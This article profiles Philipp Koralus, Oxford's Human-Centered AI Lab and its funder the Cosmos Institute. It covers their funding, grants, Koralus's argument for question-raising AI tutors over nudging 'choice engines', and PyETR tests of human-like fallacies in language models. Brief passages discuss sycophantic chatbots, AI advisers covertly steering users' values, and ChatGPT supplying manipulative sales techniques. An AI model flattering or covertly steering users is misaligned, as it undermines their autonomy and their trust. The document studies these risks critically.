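# Philipp Koralus and the Cosmos Institute: bringing philosophy into the design of AI

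## The people, the funding and the joint programmes

Philipp Koralus is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who studies how people reason. Since 2024 he has directed the university's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab), where philosophers and engineers work to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. The lab's founding supporter is the Cosmos Institute, an American nonprofit set up by the technology entrepreneur Brendan McCord. Koralus and McCord both want AI to make people better at thinking and deciding for themselves, and both worry that current systems make it tempting to stop. Cosmos funded the chair Koralus holds, pays fellowships to many of the lab's researchers and gives small grants to people who build software based on the same ideas.

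### Koralus and McCord

HAI Lab lists Koralus as the first person to take a joint doctorate in philosophy and neuroscience at Princeton. He then held fellowships at Notre Dame and at Washington University in St. Louis. Before his present post he was Oxford's Fulford Clarendon Professor of Philosophy and Cognitive Science, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's profile *Philipp Koralus*. His book *Reason and Inquiry* (2023) sets out the erotetic (question-based) theory of reason, which holds that people reason by raising questions and seeking answers to them. His 2025 paper "The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents" extends this interest to AI and argues for systems that help people question their own judgments.

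McCord came to philosophy from engineering, the navy and business. He studied at MIT and Harvard Business School, served as a submarine officer, and was founding chief executive of two AI startups that sold for $400 million, according to the Mercatus Center's *Brendan McCord*. Mercatus is a research centre at George Mason University, and McCord sits on its board. He also worked for the US Department of Defense. Mercatus credits him as author of the department's first AI strategy, while Brookings calls him "an author" of it and the founder of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In the Oxford podcast *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), he says he discovered philosophy about four years earlier, after he had sold both companies.

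### What Cosmos stands for

The Cosmos Institute introduced itself in 2024 as an alternative to both the pessimistic view that AI should be paused for fear of catastrophe and "accelerationism", which treats technology as an end in itself. Its launch post named three pillars, each linked to a historical thinker, though a fourth term has since replaced the first.

- Reason: people need access to many differing opinions if they are to find the truth, as John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty*.
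- Decentralization: control, knowledge and decisions should lie with many people and systems, in the spirit of the voluntary associations that Alexis de Tocqueville admired in America.
- Autonomy: people should be free to think and act for themselves, which takes freedom from outside control and also the inner habit of deliberating, a trait Cosmos traces to Aristotle.
- Truth-seeking: inquiry should aim at getting things right, as opposed to persuading people or holding their attention.

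By May 2025 Cosmos was listing truth-seeking, decentralization and autonomy, and Cosmos Institute's *AI is remaking the institutions of a free society* lists the same three. The move from "reason" to "truth-seeking" is a smaller change than it looks, since the 2024 post already explained reason as the pursuit of truth through open discussion. HAI Lab's mission statement still includes "reason" and adds agency, by which Koralus means the ability to take effective means to one's ends.

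Two coinages, "philosophy-to-code" and "build to know", recur in the writing of both organisations. The first is the programme of turning philosophical concepts into working software. Cosmos compares it with the way America's founders turned political philosophy into law, while HAI Lab prefers examples from computing. Bertrand Russell's work on the nature of mathematical knowledge led eventually to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer, and Michael Bratman's philosophy of practical reason shaped the design of software agents through the computer scientist Mike Wooldridge. These are good examples of influence, but weak evidence that anyone can organise it, since Russell and Turing worked decades apart and neither was following a programme. The lab answers that universities keep the relevant skills in separate departments, so nobody sees the whole path from concept to program. It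 also argues that some concepts can be judged only by running the experiment, an idea it calls "build to know".

The second new term is "philosopher-builder", a technologist who reasons about the values that should guide what he or she builds. Cosmos was calling itself an academy for philosopher-builders by May 2025, and its model of one is Benjamin Franklin. The Institute for Ethics in AI, the Oxford institute that houses the lab, has also adopted the term. Its *Philosophy to code* presents philosophy-to-code as a research area and calls for this "new kind of character". Cosmos Institute's *What will you build for?* reports that McCord told the 120 people at Cosmos's first symposium, including Koralus, that nobody in the room was a philosopher-builder yet.

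### The lab and the chair

Oxford and Cosmos announced the lab and the professorship in September 2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab* placed the lab inside the Institute for Ethics in AI, part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and named Koralus as its head and the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI. In the same announcement, McCord described two contributions from Cosmos, "founding support" for the lab and the endowment of the professorship. Daily Nous, which is read by academic philosophers, reported in *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* that Cosmos funds the lab.

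The University of Oxford's *McCord Professor of Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence Fund* (2024) sets out what the gift for the chair pays for, but states no amount. These regulations have governed the money since 15 November 2024. The fund goes towards the professor's salary, expenses and associated overheads. If another source covers those costs, or money is left over, the university may spend it on the professor's research. In return, the professor must do research and teach in philosophy, cognitive science and AI. Oxford holds the gifts as "expendable endowment", so it may spend the capital as well as the income. The fund can therefore run down, and the chair's future depends on how quickly Oxford spends it and whether more money arrives.

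Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!* attributes the institute's own income to philanthropic donations. Caroline Green, who interviewed McCord for the Oxford podcast, remarked that he had put his own money into the project. The nonprofit also has a commercial counterpart, Cosmos Holdings, which incubates and invests in startups with a philosophical bent, according to founding member Johnathan Bi in *Introducing Cosmos*.

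McCord said in the podcast that the seminars are meant to give technologists ideas, and the small grants to let them test an idea with a quick prototype. Questions too deep for a prototype go to the lab. His example was Joel Lehman, a former OpenAI research lead who wanted to study how machines might help people cultivate virtue. McCord argued that no company has a business reason to fund that research, and that at Oxford Lehman could work on it alongside people who know the philosophy of virtue.

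### Fellows at the lab

HAI Lab does not pay its members a salary and tells them to find their own funding. Members join for 90 days to a year or more, as research associates, senior research associates or affiliated students. They get lab meetings, a philosophy discussion group, an engineering studio, access to the Bodleian Library and a desk when one is free. Applicants need a plan for a specific product, such as a publishable paper, a code package or a prototype. The lab does not require a graduate degree and will consider artists.

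According to Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships*, a Cosmos Fellowship typically pays $75,000 a year, scaled to the length of stay, plus travel and, where needed, computing time. It lasts up to a year and can be extended. Fellows may also go to other host institutions, but Oxford has been a main destination. HAI Lab lists thirteen researchers under Koralus, eight of whom are labelled "Cosmos Fellow". They include Lehman; Tobias Halloran, a director at the chipmaker Nvidia; and Ayush Noori, a doctoral student who builds AI for diagnosing and treating neurological disease. Peter Danenberg, a Google DeepMind engineer working with Koralus on a system to supplement Oxford's tutorials, is listed without the label.

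The two applications are formally separate, and the lab now stresses this. In an earlier version of its notice, it told applicants that Cosmos had "kindly agreed to consider" them on a schedule that matched the lab's own deadlines. In the current version, it describes the fellowship as a separate opportunity with its own procedure, and adds that applicants who receive money from Cosmos are not guaranteed a place at the lab and that a place does not come with money.

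### The seminar and the lectures

Each summer term Koralus and McCord teach the Philosophy, AI, and Innovation seminar at St Catherine's College, mainly for graduate students in philosophy and computer science. A typical session pairs a text with a practitioner. McCord gives the example of a class that read Mill on how societies correct their errors, then heard from the head of collective intelligence at the image-generation company Midjourney. The OxTalks listings for 2025 also show Helen Nissenbaum, a Cornell philosopher of privacy, sharing a session with an Apple engineer.

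The 2026 theme was "Autonomy in the Age of Agents", agents being AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Koralus and McCord (2026), in *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar*, planned eight weeks that ran from Koralus's own paper and a primer on coding agents to a chapter of Tocqueville on the soft despotism that democracies have to fear. The guests were a mixed group:

- Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic
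- Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models
- Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, on whether AI agents force changes to institutions
- Simon Cullen of the University of North Carolina, on using agents to help people hold discussions
- Herman Cappelen of the University of Hong Kong, on what makes an AI system one individual and not several

The last week was a clinic where students who wanted money for a summer project could book ten minutes to present it and get help with the application. According to the syllabus, participants the year before had won over £14,000 in awards. Cosmos now runs a grant track for people who attend the seminar. *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists seven projects from this track, including a test of whether panels of debating AI systems contain any real moral diversity, a search for unattributed translations of early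 modern philosophy, and a clinical assistant that asks patients about their values before a medical decision.

The Cosmos lecture is the partnership's most public activity. Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave the first in October 2024 at the Oxford University Museum of Natural History, and St Catherine's College dates the lab's launch to the same evening. He spoke about "educability", his name for the human capacity to learn from experience and from other people, then chain the results together and apply them to a new situation. HAI Lab notes that Cosmos and the college sponsored the series. The organisers call it annual, but the second lecture was not held until May 2026, when, according to HAI Lab (2026), Clark spoke on autonomy to more than 400 people and McCord interviewed him afterwards. Clark already had ties to Cosmos, which had listed him among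 its Founding Fellows from the beginning.

### The grants with FIRE

The best-funded joint programme of either organisation extends well beyond Oxford. On 16 May 2025 Cosmos and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, opened a $1 million fund for open-source AI that advances truth-seeking. The total includes computing credits from the company Prime Intellect as well as cash (FIRE, 2025). Most awards are between $1,000 and $10,000. Applicants get a decision in about three weeks, and recipients have 90 days to build a working prototype. Suggested projects included an AI that challenges the user's assumptions, a forum where models debate and a crowd scores them, and a tamper-proof log of every answer a system gives. Koralus publicly supported the launch and co-wrote a magazine article introducing it, but the money comes from the other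 partners.

The first round of truth-seeking grants drew hundreds of applications and produced 27 winners, according to Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduced 24 more. Truth-seeking is now one track of a wider scheme. Of the 80 projects in the most recent round, which had a July 2026 deadline, 33 were on the truth-seeking track, 40 were on human autonomy, and seven belonged to the Oxford seminar.

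The grants are small and the deadlines short, so projects usually produce a demonstration, though some have gone further. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* describes Priori, a tool that shows the hidden choices behind an AI answer, such as its tone and the values it assumes, as controls the reader can adjust. Priori's maker has since accepted a Cosmos Fellowship. Another grantee trained a language model that predicts both a document's contents and the year it was written, and a leading computational linguistics conference accepted the paper.

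Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025) counts 140 grantees, 16 fellows and 34 research papers for 2025. These are Cosmos's own figures. The letter credits the papers to Cosmos's support for fellows, many of whom worked at HAI Lab, and its first example is a paper on AI agents by Koralus, the lab's director. The total therefore includes his own work, and it doesn't show how many of the 34 papers would have appeared without that support. The 80 projects of 2026 are the largest group of grantees so far.

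### Overlapping roles and academic independence

McCord, the donor Koralus's chair is named after, teaches a seminar with him, though university donors usually stay out of the classroom. The 2026 syllabus included an essay the two wrote together and a set of McCord's own working questions. Students from the seminar can then apply for grants from the organisation McCord chairs. At the end of 2025, McCord announced that he would also work closely with Koralus on research at the lab.

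Koralus has been a Senior Research Fellow at Cosmos since 2025, as has Vincent Wang-Maścianica, a senior research associate at his lab. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Senior Research Fellowship* describes an award that lasts from two to seven years and goes to the person, not to an institution. The amount depends on the fellow's seniority and the scope of their plans. Fellows must pledge on their honour to pursue their vision and hold one event a year to share it with the Cosmos community, but Cosmos asks for no specified outputs and does not evaluate them during the term. It calls this "in substance a no-strings-attached award", on the grounds that the pursuit of truth requires freedom from undue influence. These terms are generous by academic standards. Cosmos applies its preferences earlier, when it selects fellows through an anonymous committee that is drawn from its own community and considers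 confidential nominations.

The University of Oxford's general policy on gifts, the *Donor Charter* (2024), rules out conditions that would compromise academic freedom. It also reserves to the university the right to nominate candidates and run the search for any post a donor funds. The regulations for the McCord fund fit that policy, since they put the Humanities Board in charge of the money and give Cosmos no say in how the board spends it. The charter applies only to gifts to the university, so it does not cover a fellowship paid to an individual.

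People at Oxford disagree about how well such rules work, though their arguments concern other donors. A university spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that donors "have no influence over how Oxford academics carry out their research" and that a committee reviews major gifts on legal, ethical and reputational grounds. Another article in Cherwell called that review opaque and pointed out that some very large donors remain anonymous. The complaint about anonymity does not apply to Cosmos, which has been open about its gift except for the amount.

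Cosmos may have no need to put improper pressure on Koralus, because he already agrees with it. The lab's mission includes all three of the pillars Cosmos launched with, and Koralus and McCord had settled on a common programme before the first fellow arrived. The rules would matter if Koralus, or a later holder of the chair, came to think that Cosmos was wrong about AI. Oxford would still control the fund that pays the professor's salary, but Cosmos would still decide whether to give the fellowships that support most of the lab's researchers and the grants that its seminar students apply for.

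## Koralus's argument for AI that helps people question their own judgments

Koralus's *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025) makes the philosophical case for the programme he shares with McCord. The article appeared in *Mind & Society*, and Cosmos grants to Oxford supported the work. Koralus argues that an AI system could help people with almost any decision without replacing their own judgment, provided it works like a good philosophy tutor, raising the questions that matter and leaving the person to answer them.

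### The dilemma

Modern life gives people more and more opportunities, and each one requires decisions. Koralus expects AI to speed this up. People who refuse its help may fall behind competitors who accept it and eventually lose faith in their ability to get things done, which would be a loss of agency. People who accept its help everywhere risk losing their autonomy, because the priorities behind their choices are less and less their own. Koralus calls this way of living "autocomplete for life", a phrase he borrows from McCord.

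In a January 2026 lecture, published in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, Koralus argues that the pressure to delegate to AI will grow. People become more productive when they use AI at a higher level of their thinking, since stating a broad goal often works better than managing each step. Delegating at that level therefore brings the largest gains, but it also most threatens their autonomy. As a solution, he proposes "autonomy preserving intelligence augmentation", meaning help that makes people more capable without taking over their judgment.

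Koralus thinks nudging, an older policy idea, already shows what is wrong with one way of denying the dilemma. On this view, developers could instruct AI to improve people's lives within liberal limits, and whatever is worth having in agency and autonomy would follow.

### Are nudges inevitable?

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts what people choose without removing any option. The standard example is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the book that made the idea famous, holds that general objections to nudging are pointless because nudges are inevitable. For example, the employer's other default, leaving staff out until they opt in, is also a nudge. The employer could instead require everyone to choose, but Sunstein (2017) argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*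 that this is coercive in its own way, because people often do not wish to choose and making them do so overrides their wishes.

Koralus replies first that framing matters less often than popular books suggest. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that are both systematic and large. One of the best known, people's tendency to overvalue things they already own, shrinks as they gain trading experience. He also cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. For many choices, then, there are plenty of neutral ways to put the question. This evidence is also a problem for Koralus, though he does not say so, because a technique that barely works poses little threat to autonomy. His case depends on AI making nudges stronger or far more common.

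Koralus accepts that some defaults are unavoidable, because nobody has the attention to decide everything. But he distinguishes defaults that grew up over time from those that a team of behavioural scientists built to get a result. Many old cities have street plans that no planner drew, and Koralus sees nothing to gain from calling them "urban planning". Sunstein's usage is broad enough to count even a romantic full moon as part of the "architecture" of a choice. Sunstein also doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act is coherent. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs that distinction, whatever its place in private morality, because such a government must leave many things alone.

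On this argument, officials can still use nudges, but they have to justify each one on its merits, as they would any other policy. Sunstein comes close to agreeing, since he rejects nudges that manipulate people or serve illicit ends.

### What defaults do to learning

Koralus's deeper objection comes from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge spread across a society. Prices emerge from the decisions of many buyers and sellers. Scientific knowledge similarly comes from scattered teams that set their own agendas and criticise one another's work, and no agency decides what "the science" is. Koralus values both systems more for their ability to correct themselves when the world changes than for what they have produced so far.

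He applies this to pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension that required no decisions from them, so taking whatever the employer offered was a sensible habit. It became a bad habit when the financial environment and the rules changed. Automatic enrolment deals with the immediate problem, and Koralus allows that it may be as justified as a diversion sign after a planned road closure. But like the old pensions, it keeps people from thinking about financial planning, and so may leave them unready for the next change. The default itself might even cause that change. Default plans favour index funds, which hold a broad range of listed shares, and a large enough shift of money into them could make markets less stable or the economy less innovative. Another possibility is that privately owned AI companies absorb so much of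 the economy that funds of listed shares lose out.

Koralus offers these as possibilities, not forecasts. He identifies a possible harm that an ordinary evaluation would miss, because measuring how much people save this year does not show whether they could cope with different rules in twenty years. But he does not estimate the size of that harm or give evidence that workers who have to choose for themselves learn more about saving, and some of those workers will never fill in the form.

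### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein, too, criticizes ordinary nudges, because a good average effect can hide harm to some people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people they are meant to help. The same is true of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) proposes "choice engines" as a remedy. These are AI systems that learn about a person's situation and preferences and then recommend what to choose.

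Sunstein's main example is buying a car. He cites a study in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A choice engine could show a buyer that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 over ten years, rank the options for that buyer, and still let the buyer choose any car. It could show the ranking with and without the cost of carbon emissions. For pensions, it could set different defaults for a 30-year-old worker and a 60-year-old worker.

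The proposal is attractive because many people would be glad of the help, and it is hard to see how learning what a car will cost to run makes a buyer less free. Sunstein also warns that choice engines might be crude or biased, and that their designers might want to exploit customers. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it gave him ten techniques, with some ethical caveats. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) restates the case, drawing on Mill and Hayek, and again calls for legal safeguards. He gave a lecture with the same title in May 2026 at the institute that houses Koralus's lab, where he is also a fellow, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Fifth Annual Lecture*.

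Koralus thinks personalisation makes nudges worse, because the public can no longer hold anyone to account for them. People can argue about whether a warning on a bottle should be there because they all see the same one, but they lack that shared experience when only some of them see it. A general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Sunstein says officials owe citizens transparency, so this is a problem even by his own standards. Koralus does not discuss the possibility that an auditor with access to the system could compare what different people see, though the public would then have to trust the auditor.

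Koralus also asks who would control the AI. Nobody would buy a personal assistant that showed them gruesome pictures, so a personalised version of the warning label makes sense only if someone other than the user runs the AI. This seems right for warning labels but less convincing for advice about cars, which buyers might well pay for. Another of his arguments covers both cases. People find out what they value partly by making decisions, so a system involved in most of their decisions would gradually shape the standards they use to judge its advice and to decide whether to keep using it.

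McCord makes a related point in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, his reply to "Liberal AI". A choice engine is supposed to recommend what people would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. A late-night snack could be a failure of self-control or a pleasure the person is entitled to prefer. Sunstein's best answer, in *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, is to look at what people actually choose when they are informed, attentive and free of biases such as impatience. That replaces some guesswork with evidence, but it doesn't settle McCord's question, because a researcher must classify impatience as a bias before looking for people who are free of it.

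### Judgments that survive further questions

Koralus's alternative starts from an old contrast between rhetoric and philosophy. Rhetoric changes people's views for a practical purpose, whether or not this brings them closer to the truth. He regards the recommender systems behind social media and shopping sites as automated rhetoric. Philosophy shows that an outside intelligence can change a person's mind without taking it over.

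He illustrates this with a puzzle from introductory courses. Suppose someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A friend then describes a person who, at noon, looks at a watch that has stopped at twelve. That person believes it is noon, has a good reason to, and is right. Asked whether the person knows it is noon, most people conclude that the person does not, and give up the definition. Although someone else raised the question, they answered it themselves, and it would have changed their view in the same way if they had thought of it on their own.

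Koralus bases his argument on the theory of reasoning in his 2023 book. He holds that human reason has a built-in aim called "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which a person would keep their judgment if asked any of an appropriate range of further questions. On his account, if a question helps someone towards this state, the resulting view is still their own, no matter who asked the question.

People seek this equilibrium only "weakly". Anyone who tried to raise every possible question would never decide anything, so the minimum requirement is to respond to questions when they come up. A person enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to wonder whether a better dinner is going on elsewhere. A judgment can be in equilibrium even if the person who holds it has never examined it, as long as it would survive examination. This is why Koralus thinks people should arrange their surroundings so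 that quick answers tend to be good ones. Someone who has stocked the fridge with care can eat whatever looks appealing and would not regret it on reflection, but choosing this way is less reliable when the fridge is full of cake and champagne.

Koralus applies the idea to software with a food-delivery example. He imagines himself in a hurry in a large city, choosing from an almost endless menu. He would normally order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. If he stopped to think about protein, vegetables and a short delivery journey, he would probably order the same thing, so his quick choice is in equilibrium. Then the platform adds a large banner promoting what is most popular in his area today. The designer may mean well, since popularity reflects the experience of many customers and the platform cannot vouch for every restaurant itself. But Koralus worries that he is missing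 out and orders the popular dish. If he asked himself why its popularity should matter to him, he would drop it as a reason, so this choice is not in equilibrium, even though the banner removed no options and may have been accurate.

The verdict depends on what Koralus cares about. A visitor who knows none of the restaurants might count popularity as good evidence of quality, and could stand by the choice after plenty of questions. Banners can therefore pass the test, and so can some choice engines. One that tells a car buyer about fuel savings, for example, raises a consideration the buyer would want to have faced. Koralus and Sunstein have more in common than their exchange suggests, since both judge a choice by what the person would think in better conditions. Sunstein's conditions are good information and freedom from bias, while Koralus's are an appropriate range of questions. McCord's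 challenge to Sunstein applies to Koralus too, because someone has to decide what range is appropriate.

### Who chooses the questions?

Koralus admits that nobody can completely settle which questions belong in an inquiry, because doing so would take another inquiry with the same problem. He relies instead on communities to set the limits. Scientists, for example, rightly don't ask whether an evil demon is faking their data. Philosophers who disagree about almost everything still tend to agree on whether a piece of work is competent, because they share a sense of which questions it had to address. Koralus calls a structured set of such questions an "inquiry complex". It changes as the community learns, and he wants AI assistants to hold inquiry complexes for a broad range of subjects.

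The assistant would act like a good tutor, who makes sure the student knows the main positions and has faced the main questions, then helps the student reach a considered view. A new student may have no idea what the tutor thinks. The two can both reach equilibrium and still disagree, because some answers rest on intuitions that differ from person to person.

Choosing the questions could still be a nudge, since it can change what people conclude without removing any option. Koralus explicitly says that the tutor's own view guides which questions come up. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Lang raises a similar doubt about proposals for "Socratic" AI in general, asking what would govern the questions of a system presented as having no values of its own. Koralus need not present the tutor that way. He answers the worry about nudging by arguing that a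 nudge aims at a particular outcome, while the tutor's question works only through the student's own answer, which may go against the tutor.

That difference is real, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving her job, and her assistant asks only about what she would lose. Every question is fair, and she answers each one honestly. She could still end up with a judgment that survives all of them but that she would have abandoned at the first question about what she might gain. Koralus can rightly reply that the range of questions was too narrow. But then protecting her autonomy depends on the list of questions being complete, and she is badly placed to notice what is missing from it.

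An AI tutor would also have unusual authority. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, quotes the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who imagines a system telling its user that they felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. The system might be wrong, but few people could argue with its memory. Lang replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that thirty close friends who said the same thing would be just as persuasive. His reply works if the system reports the record fairly, which a user who cannot check 132 occasions has to take on trust.

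Relying on communities also means deciding which ones to trust. Koralus wants communities of truth-seekers, but members of a conspiracy forum also share a firm sense of which questions are important, and most would say they seek the truth. He concedes in a footnote that decentralization guarantees neither openness to new ideas nor incentives that favour truth. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), which is about personalised AI advisers, not Koralus, Queloz argues that the public should be able to contest the norms such systems apply. Koralus would leave this to users, who choose which communities to join. That protects them from a central authority, but they can still choose a bad community.

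### The proposed system

Koralus's system would be highly personal. It would work from the inquiry complexes of its own user and help that user reach equilibrium with as little mental effort as possible. This last condition is his protection against an assistant that pesters people with questions they never asked for. Because the system could affect almost any part of someone's life, he adds further requirements:

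- Privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought, which he considers a higher standard than freedom of expression, since people who fear exposure may censor themselves while they are still making up their minds.
- Security against outsiders who try to insert instructions or impersonate the system.
- User ownership, so that no company or government can change the system without permission or cut off the service.
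- Mutual learning, in which systems learn from users and from one another, as far as users allow, and pool their inquiry complexes.
- A marketplace where both AI systems and inquiry complexes compete.
- A modular design that lets users add new technology as it appears. It might, for example, store the inquiry complexes separately from the model that does the processing, so that users need not trust an outside company with private data.

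Koralus has attacked personalised nudges for being hard to hold to account, and now asks for a highly personalised system. These positions are consistent, because he objected to personalised interventions that are controlled centrally, and here the user is in charge. But the public would find it just as hard to see what these systems were doing.

The marketplace creates a different risk. Koralus wants systems to compete on effectiveness, ease of use and "alignment with user personality", but people may well prefer questions they already know how to answer. A man who is sure of his business plan could pick an inquiry complex that tests the details but never challenges his judgment by asking whether anyone wants the product. Koralus knows that AI can flatter, and in the January lecture he imagines Bilbo Baggins, the hobbit who owns a corrupting magic ring, taking advice from a sycophantic chatbot.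 Yet he offers no specific safeguard for users who choose to be flattered. His closest reply is that people naturally seek truth and normally prefer reality to fiction, which is hard to reconcile with the success of the recommender systems he criticises.

Users who do want a challenge can run some simple checks. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) advises researchers to ask their question before revealing which answer they favour, and to ask it from both a personalised account and one with no history. If the answers differ, the system may be telling them what they want to hear. These checks help only people who already suspect a problem.

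### Philosophers and sophists

Manipulative questions can look just like helpful ones. In the lecture, Koralus goes so far as to say that no fixed sequence of questions would mark someone out as a philosopher and not a sophist, since sophists also raise questions and point out objections. The difference lies in the aim of the conversation. A philosopher asks because both people are trying to find the truth. The 2025 paper had already drawn the consequence for AI: a system can support someone's truth-seeking only if it seeks truth itself, with enough independence to have grounds for its help. (In the lecture Koralus goes on to wonder whether it would need some autonomy of its own.)

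If only the aim separates a philosopher from a sophist, and the questions do not reveal the aim, then nobody can tell from a single conversation which one an assistant is. Koralus does not explain how anyone would check. Owning the system is not enough, because its owner can control the settings without knowing what training put there. Lang, whose own design would take in information only from the user, calls it a "tricky epistemic challenge" to verify that an adviser is not a Trojan horse for someone else's values.

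A less demanding standard might be easier to test. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that on some theories of knowledge, an AI system need not understand truth or intend anything, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. They want trustworthy systems to be falsifiable as well as competent. Researchers could check, across thousands of conversations, whether an assistant raises questions that are inconvenient for the company that made it, and whether users who start with different values still reach different conclusions, as a good tutor's students would. A sophist might go unnoticed in one conversation, but would find it harder to hide a pattern of pushing thousands of people in the same direction. Such tests are compatible with Koralus's claim about fixed sequences, though his paper does not propose any.

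## What the lab and its fellows have built and tested

The lab's most complete translation of philosophy into code is PyETR, a program that implements Koralus's theory of reasoning. Researchers have used it to compare the mistakes of language models with those of people. The software closest to his proposed AI tutor is newer and much less tested.

### The erotetic theory as a formal system

Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013), in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, first worked out the theory for reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if". They proposed that people treat one premise as a question and the next as the strongest possible answer to it. This often gives the right result, but it fails on puzzles like this one:

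- Either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden.
- Jane is kneeling by the fire.

Most people conclude that Jane is looking at the TV. Around 80% of participants accepted the inference in an earlier experiment with almost the same wording, by the psychologists Walsh and Johnson-Laird. But both premises would be true and the conclusion false if Jane were kneeling by the fire with her eyes shut while Mark stood at the window and peered into the garden.

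According to the erotetic theory, the word "or" raises a question with two possible answers, one about Jane and one about Mark. The statement that Jane is kneeling matches part of the answer about Jane and nothing in the answer about Mark. People want to settle the question, so they treat the partial match as a complete one, discard the answer about Mark, and conclude that Jane is kneeling and looking at the TV.

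The question that exposes the error is "Is Jane kneeling by the fire?", asked before the second premise arrives. It splits the alternative about Mark in two, so the reasoner now has three cases to consider:

- Jane is kneeling and looking at the TV.
- Mark is at the window, peering into the garden, and Jane is kneeling.
- Mark is at the window, peering into the garden, and Jane is not kneeling.

Learning that Jane is kneeling rules out only the last case. Mark may still be at the window, and if he is, we can't tell where Jane is looking.

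Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that the remedy works in general for this kind of logic. Someone who raises such a question about every basic statement in the premises, before taking in each premise, will never draw an invalid conclusion. The proof gives Koralus a mathematical basis for saying that questions protect judgment, but it is far from enough for his AI tutor, because it relies on the premises of a logic puzzle to supply the complete list of questions. It doesn't provide a way to make such a list for ordinary decisions, which don't come with one.

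### PyETR

In *Erotetic theory and human reasoning in Python*, Todd (2023) describes how his software company turned the mathematics of Koralus's book into Python functions. The resulting package, PyETR, is open source, and its licence lists Koralus, Sean Moss and Mark Todd as copyright holders. The user enters premises as symbolic formulas, and the program returns the conclusion that erotetic theory predicts people will draw, whether or not it is valid.

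PyETR works on "views". According to HAI Lab's *Overview*, a view contains a set of alternatives, any supposition they depend on, and a record of which topics are "at issue". Two views with the same logical content can therefore lead to different conclusions, which is how PyETR reproduces the effects of wording on human reasoning.

PyETR takes formulas as input, not English sentences, and the theory does not cover how wording or context puts a topic at issue. A person has to decide what is at issue when translating a problem into formulas. This is manageable for puzzles, but it would be a serious obstacle to checking someone's reasoning in an ordinary conversation.

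### Do language models make human mistakes?

If correct and mistaken reasoning come from the same habits, a language model trained on human writing should pick up both. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, tested this on three generations of OpenAI models with 61 problems, compiled from the main examples in Koralus's book. GPT-4 got the puzzle about Jane and the TV wrong. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica then tried two remedies on the problems where a model had made a predicted mistake. One was to tell the model to reason step by step, and the other was to tell it to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives.

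| Model | Correct answers | Predicted fallacies | Fallacies blocked by step-by-step prompt | Fallacies blocked by question prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 18% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 33% | 4 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 34% | 8 of 19 | 7 of 19 |

GPT-4 gave more correct answers than GPT-3 but also committed more human-like fallacies. Raising questions helped GPT-3.5 greatly but worked no better than the ordinary prompt for the other two models.

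A set of 61 examples from one book is small, and models may have seen some of the classic puzzles in training. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used PyETR to generate new puzzles. All five authors, including Koralus, belonged to the lab, and Richardson and Kearns held Cosmos Fellowships during the project.

Their program picked a simple reasoning pattern from the book, altered it at random, for example by negating a statement, and added it to a list of premises. It stopped when the problem reached a set size and PyETR predicted a single definite conclusion that was a fallacy. The researchers generated 400 problems this way and dropped 17 that broke the rules. They rewrote the remaining 383 in everyday English on 12 themes, such as an alchemist working out whether "cosmic dust" is "transmuting", and asked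 38 models what, if anything, followed.

Among stronger models, a larger share of the wrong answers were fallacies that the theory predicts. This share had a moderate rank correlation (0.360, p = 0.0265) with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Two other measures of strength showed the same trend in the smaller groups of models that had them. Strength had no correlation with the proportion of correct answers, which averaged 40.6%, or with the overall proportion of fallacies, so the result does not mean that stronger models reason worse.

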